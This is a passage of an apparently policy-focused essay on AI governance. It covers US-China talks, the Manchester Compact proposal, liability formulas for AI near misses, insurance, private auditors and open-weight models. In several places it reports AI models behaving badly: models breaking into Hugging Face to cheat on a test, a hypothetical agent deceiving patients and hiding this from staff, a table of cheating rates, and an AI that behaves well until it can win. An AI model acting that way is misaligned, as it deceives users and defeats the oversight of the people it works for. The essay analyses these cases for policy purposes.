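None of this is support for a halt. Qing wants countries to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. Qing also defends each state's right to choose its own form of regulation, which would be hard to reconcile with American inspectors approving Chinese training runs, and criticizes repeated export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. The draft treaty would deny chips to outsiders and give two countries a veto over everyone else, so Qing would have reason to object to it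 even though China would be one of the two.

In July another commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), had discussed the break-in at Hugging Face. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety, but insisted that the answer was faster regulation and never a refusal to develop AI. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

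The evidence contradicts the claim that Chinese officials don't care about losing control of AI. It doesn't show that they would accept a halt, and one essay may express only the journal's view. But the American government hasn't offered them a halt, so the claim that they would refuse is still a prediction. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Such a limited agreement would at least test whether either side lets the other check anything.

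### From the United Nations to the Manchester Compact

By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments in TIME to prohibit it at once rather than wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Miotti's point about timing is sound if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, because a warning may then come too late or not at all. But it doesn't settle exactly what to prohibit, which the 2025 statement had also left open.

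World leaders discussed the matter at the United Nations later that month, in a week that Aguirre (2026) describes in *Statement*. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

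Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought this was welcome but not enough. He wanted every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, hold companies liable, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. That halt is narrower than stopping all frontier training, and most of his proposals are ordinary regulatory tools. But programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, so a regulator would need to decide how much automated help counts as self-improvement.

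Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more modest proposal on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that countries should agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

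| Proposal | What would have to stop | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter of March 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research that makes training cheaper | Possibly decades |
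| Aguirre's demands | Development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | No end date given |
| Guterres's "responsible pacing" | Nothing, but progress would be slower | Not specified |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing | Not specified |

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place for such a promise than a group of allies. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors. A commitment to human control would also be easy to sign, because no government says it wants to lose control. The independent checks could matter more, if countries agree on who does them and what happens when a company fails one.

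Trump objected at the UN to international government of AI, but two months later he was willing to discuss guardrails with Xi. A deal between two powers, which is central to the draft treaty, may therefore be easier to reach than one among twenty. Scher and colleagues already propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures, much like Burnham's list, and to add stricter limits as political support grows. They recommend locating AI chips and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing now. Both steps would be useful even if no halt followed. But while limits are phased in, companies install more chips, governments may build secret data centres, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheat would have to hide.

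## 2025–2026: lawsuits, insurers and private auditors

Liability needs no treaty or new agency, so it could start working long before any international halt. Its great weakness is that a company can't lose more than it owns, however large the disaster, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for AI, proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer should also pay for the risk of the catastrophe.

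### Paying for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from the staff. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would divide this sum among the patients as punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Each would get $20 million on top of the $100,000.

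He would combine this with strict liability. A negligence rule requires only established safety practices, and the most valuable ones for frontier AI may not exist yet. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to try to develop them.

The right amount of punitive damages for a small accident depends on how likely that accident was. Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of harm, which nobody could pay for, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident, which the developer could pay for. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. Because the court can award damages only if the small accident happens, it must award $10 billion in punitive damages to make the developer's expected payment $100 million.

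Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula:

punitive damages = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected catastrophic harm ($100 million here), CP is the plaintiff's actual loss ($10 million), and CT is the payable harm that the developer should have expected (1% of $10 million, or $100,000). EP measures how much precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the accident risk also halve the catastrophe risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophe risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP for all payable accidents. When EP equals EA, the formula again gives $10 billion. If a chatbot misquoted an air fare, EP would be close to zero, so the chatbot's owner would owe almost nothing extra.

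Weil's drug-trial example leaves out the chance of an accident. Damages of $2 billion are right only if an accident in the trial was certain. If the chance was 10%, damages should be $20 billion. The table shows how this chance affects damages in the invented case.

| Chance of the $10 million accident | Punitive damages needed | Ratio to the actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | 100 to 1 |
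| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 10,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | 100,000 to 1 |

A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay only in the first two rows. The proposal therefore works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes, as Weil accepts. Yudkowsky mainly fears an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, which would cause a catastrophe with no smaller accident beforehand as a warning.

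Even the $10 billion award would conflict with the US Constitution's limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages. It held that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At nine to one, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages after the accident, so before the accident it would expect to pay $900,000 for a risk with $100 million in expected harm.

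Some precedent supports Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, and almost all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Legislators could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil wants, but they can't override the constitutional limit in *Williams*. A fine set by statute and paid to the state might avoid that limit, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

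Juries would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Weil suggests that testers estimate the chance that a model could cause one in a particular way, and then the chance that it would do so if it could. If these are 10% and 1 in 10,000, multiplying them gives the 1 in 100,000 used above. If an expert put the second chance at 1 in 1,000 instead, damages would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

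Weil replies that every safety policy rests on an estimate like this, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That knowledge helps less than it seems to, because under his own formula the jury has to use the risk as a reasonable person would have judged it at release. Experts can use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but they may not raise their probability estimates just because it happened.

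He also concedes that liability can't deal with some effects of open weights. If Meta published a model, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed and caused an accident, no court would hold Meta responsible. He thinks this may justify regulating open models directly.

### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a similar scheme a year earlier. He thought a sudden AI catastrophe unlikely but wanted a rule that would cost little if he was right and help a lot if he was wrong. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and this formula:

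damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier above 1. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven describe the AI: it improved itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that the owners monitored it negligently.

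With M and H both at $10 million and F at 3, the damages would be:

| Warning signs (N) | Damages |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $20 million |
| 3 | $540 million |
| 5 | $4.9 billion |
| 8 | $131 billion |

Weil's drug-trial system arguably shows three of the signs, since it acted as an agent, deceived people and escaped its owners' notice. Hanson's formula would then give $540 million, compared with Weil's $2 billion. Developers could calculate the amount in advance, and no jury would have to estimate the odds of extinction. But legislators would have to choose M and F without knowing those odds any better than a jury would, and it seems odd to treat theft and self-improvement as equally alarming. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

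### Suits against AI companies

The injury suits filed so far concern more ordinary harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI after he died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. By October 2026 the company faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida sued in June, and eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states.

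*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a 978% rise in the cumulative number of American lawsuits about generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The 137% rise in the last of those years is more informative, because there were very few such suits in 2021. Many of the suits are about copyright.

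The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that breaks a published safety promise is easier to charge with deception than one that promised nothing, so such inquiries complement disclosure laws, which require companies to make these promises.

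Private victims have a stronger case if AI counts as a product, because American courts hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but usually not for services or ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over a chatbot app that her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The claims could cover defects in the app's design but not the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

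In some of the worst kinds of misuse, such as a model explaining how to make a virus, the harm would come from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable when readers of its mushroom guide ate a poisonous species. A developer would probably cite that case, though a model that plans and carries out an attack is much less like a book.

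The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software and AI as products, but the EU withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. British law mostly treats AI as a service, so a victim there has to prove negligence.

Business customers face a different obstacle because OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most 1% of its loss. Developers do protect customers against intellectual property claims. CSIS notes that even large customers have little leverage over such terms when only a handful of firms sell frontier models, which limits the bargaining Coase would have expected.

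WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that California's SB 1119, signed in September, lets children sue for actual harm caused by a companion chatbot service's violations. The state's other new AI and privacy laws leave enforcement to public authorities.

### How an insurer can make its customers safer

An insurer that covers a company's accidents earns more when the company has fewer of them. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes how insurers can reduce accidents by charging careless companies more, refusing to cover those that don't meet a safety standard, and inspecting companies while they are covered. Trout works for an AI insurer, though he did the research before he joined.

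Insurers can also pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a safety study costs $50 million and would save each of five developers $20 million in damages. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $100 million. Car insurers funded crash tests for this reason. After American states made employers liable for injuries to workers in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed.

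Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked few probing questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Trout admits that some of these insurers' lawyers kept investigators' findings from the customer to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He says the insurers have since improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections.

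His best evidence on rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers were roughly right. But at their rate, a hundred reactors would have an incident every four years, so people could soon check the estimate against experience, which nobody could do with a 1-in-100,000 estimate.

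### The retreat of 2026

Most insurers have so far tried to avoid AI risk instead of managing it. Standard clauses excluding generative AI from general business policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups asked for permission to use AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use the clause, and AIG said it had no plans to. The broadest wording, from W.R. Berkley, excludes any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

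The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for insurability and found that it clearly failed three. For example, the largest possible loss is too big, and insurers can't see how their customers use AI. Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately, but if thousands of customers run the same model, one fault could make them all claim at once.

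Many older policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Such "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, according to research by the specialist insurer AIUC described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. That is a fair suspicion about this figure, since AIUC sells such policies. But it is uncertain what existing policies cover. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* points out that most policies against hacking require a human attacker or malicious code. The intruders at Hugging Face were AI models acting on their own, so it is unclear whether the company's policy would pay.

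A lack of insurance is more likely to restrain a small firm that wants to use AI than a large one that builds it. A CSIS study argues that for most American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Frontier developers, however, have kept working without full insurance. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks and faces claims for billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's auditing bill, SB 813, paid for the CSIS study, which recommends licensing auditors.

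A few specialist insurers do offer cover in return for inspection. AIUC, whose launch Fortune (2025) reported, insures AI agents for up to $50 million if they pass quarterly tests against its own standard. Armilla covers up to $25 million. Munich Re pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These policies are close to what Trout has in mind, but $50 million is only 0.5% of the $10 billion the developer in Weil's scheme might owe.

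### Compulsory cover and a public backstop

Developers have little reason to buy insurance against a disaster that would bankrupt them anyway. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) therefore proposes making it compulsory. Insurers would reset the price each year and whenever a company began a major training run or published a model's weights. Publishers of open models would then have to consider the extra risk before deciding whether to release a model, though a university group might be unable to afford the premium.

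Compulsory insurance depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) note in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that if the law excuses developers from paying for some harm, premiums will no longer reflect the real risk.

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. If its policy pays up to $50 billion, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe adds $500,000 to its expected costs, although the expected harm is $100 million. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks and wants public oversight of them. The punitive damages he proposes for near misses could make premiums reflect some of that risk, but California and New York, among other states, don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

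Several proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under the act, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a large accident all operators pay into a common fund. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which AIUC wrote with other insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, mentions government backstops for AI catastrophes. In CSIS's version, private insurance would cover the first $500 million, the industry would pay the next layer (in the low tens of billions), and the government would pay the rest. If the industry's layer were $20 billion, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster.

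The middle layer would probably do the most for safety, because each developer would have to pay for its rivals' accidents and would want them to be careful. The government's layer would compensate victims but give developers no reason to be careful, unless they paid for that coverage in proportion to their risk. Weil rejected the nuclear model in 2024 for this reason, adding that regulators know how to make reactors safe but not AI. By 2026 he was willing to adopt the model's shared payments and even a public backstop, alongside damages for near misses.

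A nuclear accident also happens in one known place, whereas a fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and somebody would have to decide whether those losses counted as one catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an act of war had caused $1.4 billion of damage.

### Auditors who compete for customers

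Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government might set a maximum accident rate, for example, and require every developer to hire a licensed private regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest methods that work, and would lose their licences if their clients exceeded that rate.

This should work well for frequent accidents, which government can count, but it is much harder with rare ones. Suppose the target is a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 1,000, and a lax regulator lets its clients run a yearly chance of 1 in 100. After ten years, there is still a 90% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the lax regulator will look as good as a strict one.

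California's SB 813 at first resembled Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave developers immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May, the bill only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could try to disprove this, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

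Immunity removes a developer's reason to do anything the certificate doesn't require. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of expected damage, but the certifier hasn't thought of it. A developer will take the precaution if it is liable for the damage, but not if it has immunity.

The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. If somebody sues, the court can consider an audit but need not accept it as proof of care. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state AI laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI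 supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared a separate set of Californian standards.

Connecticut will license up to five private auditors in a voluntary trial from July 2027, and their approval will count as evidence in court. WilmerHale lists Virginia as a third state with an auditing framework, but CSIS says Virginia has only ordered a study.

The main objection to all these schemes is that developers choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took their securities to whichever agency would rate them highest, and both Weil and The Dispatch see the same danger here. CSIS replies that the state will license AI auditors and can check their independence. California also forbids audit fees that depend on the result. But a company can still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be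 lenient. Weil adds that to spot lenient auditors, a government would need much of the expertise it was hoping they would provide.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The state didn't need to know more about pollution than the auditors did. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring emissions, but California could assign auditors in the same way. SB 813 doesn't require it to, and the six companies in the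 White House accord of September 2026 will also hire their own.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

Auditors might stay honest if customers demanded it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might electrocute. But if a terrorist used an AI model in an attack, the victims would usually not be the model's customers.

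Buyers have reasons to avoid models that cheat on tasks, for instance by faking a successful test. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares AI agents in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
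| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If each case of cheating cost the buyer $5, and the models cheated as often in the buyer's own work, cheating would cost 4 cents a task with GPT-6.2 Astra and $3.14 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The buyer should be willing to pay about $3.10 more per task for GPT-6.2 Astra. If someone else bore the $5 cost, a buyer who cared only about money would pay nothing extra. The two Google models also differ so much that a company's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat.

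It is too early to tell whether the tracker has changed what anyone buys. If it does, people other than the buyers might benefit, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. But developers could respond by training models to cheat in ways that Gray Swan's scenarios don't catch.

Governments are large customers too, and they have reason to care about harm to others. California now requires companies that want to sell AI to the state to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state could ask for evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same contracts.

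## 2025–2026: open models close to the frontier

Audits, insurance premiums and purchasing rules influence companies that sell AI. They work less well for open-weight models, because people who download the weights sign no contract and the publisher may be a foreign company that American courts have little power over. This mattered less when the best open models were far behind the closed ones.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of findings, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 in December 2024. If a Chinese company could publish a model this good, an American limit on open weights would mainly have removed the American open models that competed with it.

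Later that year, however, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, security and even cost, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

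Meanwhile, the American government gave up its first attempt to control weights. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped an open release, though it treated weights as a dangerous export. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule on 13 May and told officials not to enforce it.

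In 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it official policy to promote them. The plan left the decision to publish weights to developers. It also called for government support for open models, because they might become the world's standard in business and research. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two weeks later.

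### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, reopened the argument on 16 July 2026 when it launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It published the weights on 27 July, as promised (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). American officials and company heads had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind (Axios, 2026, *China just erased America's AI lead*). But K3 ranked third on one independent index, second on another and first in a test of building web pages (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models.

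Five days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test for which it had turned off their safeguards. Uren expected that open models would soon be capable of similar attacks, and that someone would strip their safeguards too.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), had been the best open model for hacking and scored 24%. But CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

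The second test was a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, somebody who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and failed attempts set off no alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

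### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that did as well. Using this method, AISI found in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro but not K3. Other estimates vary. CAISI put V4 eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

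| Estimate | Ability | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 of June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. The table therefore doesn't show a steady trend, and it gives little support to the claim that open models have caught up.

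A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After such a jump, an open model six months behind may be much weaker than frontier models, but open models may make the same jump within the year.

The gap matters for policy because it is the time the government has to prepare. In the earlier example of NTIA's "policymaking runway", the government needed 18 months to test a closed model and write a rule. With a gap of 4 to 7 months, the rule would arrive 11 to 14 months late. That strengthens the case for agreeing on triggers in advance.

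Open models are also cheaper to attack with. At list prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What is known about misuse

These tests measure what models can do. There is much less evidence about what people have done with the models. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate its worst-case risks by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even after this training, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" level of danger, though it was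 slightly better at biology than existing open models.

The test accounted for malicious fine-tuning, as a worst-case test of an open model should. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and its reassurance rested partly on comparing gpt-oss with models that were already public, a baseline that rises with each release.

The best experiment on biology is also fairly reassuring. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the individual tasks gave a best estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

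The participants used leading models of mid-2025. If open models are 4 to 10 months behind, they reached that level between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. The trial is therefore decent evidence that open models of that period gave novices no dramatic advantage in the laboratory. It provides little evidence about K3, or about people who already have some training.

The figures on software flaws are more worrying but harder to interpret. Security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before, so the number exploited roughly doubled to about 1,400.

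Many of the people who find and report flaws are defenders, so a higher total is partly good news. The figures also don't separate open models from closed ones. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Since nobody can cut off the users of an open model, the practical defence is to deliver fixes faster.

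### Safeguards that survive publication

Filters and account bans don't work on a downloaded model, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts useful for biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and didn't noticeably harm other abilities. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The tenfold gain in resistance mentioned at the start comes from this experiment.

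The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who can find the right documents can bypass much of the protection. The models were also tiny compared with K3, and a model a few hundred times larger might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

In October 2026 Moonshot said it had tried a similar method for hacking, removing data about cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is an encouraging sign that a publisher of open weights will give up some ability for safety without a law requiring it. But hacking is much closer to ordinary programming than weapons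 biology is to ordinary biology. A model that understands code well already has much of what it needs for hacking, so filtering will probably protect less against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. Moonshot's promise also allows K3.1 Pro to be as good at hacking as the best existing model.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Within days of K3's launch, reports that officials might limit Chinese models led to the industry letter of 24 July. The letter had 77 signatories at first (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google joined after a few days, but Anthropic did not sign.

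In the letter that Microsoft published, the signatories warned about dependence on a few providers and argued that open models can reduce costs, because a business can use a cheap, specialised one for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. They accepted that modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse, but argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared data and tests, and no premature restrictions on open models.

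Hugging Face's response to the July break-in supports the point about defenders. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safeguards blocked its requests because the developers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so no sensitive data left the company. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would usually take days.

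Closed developers could fix part of this problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, but they would find it harder to offer the same privacy. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI raises a different objection in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, pointing out that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. If defenders are much slower to use a model, equal access to it doesn't give them an equal chance.

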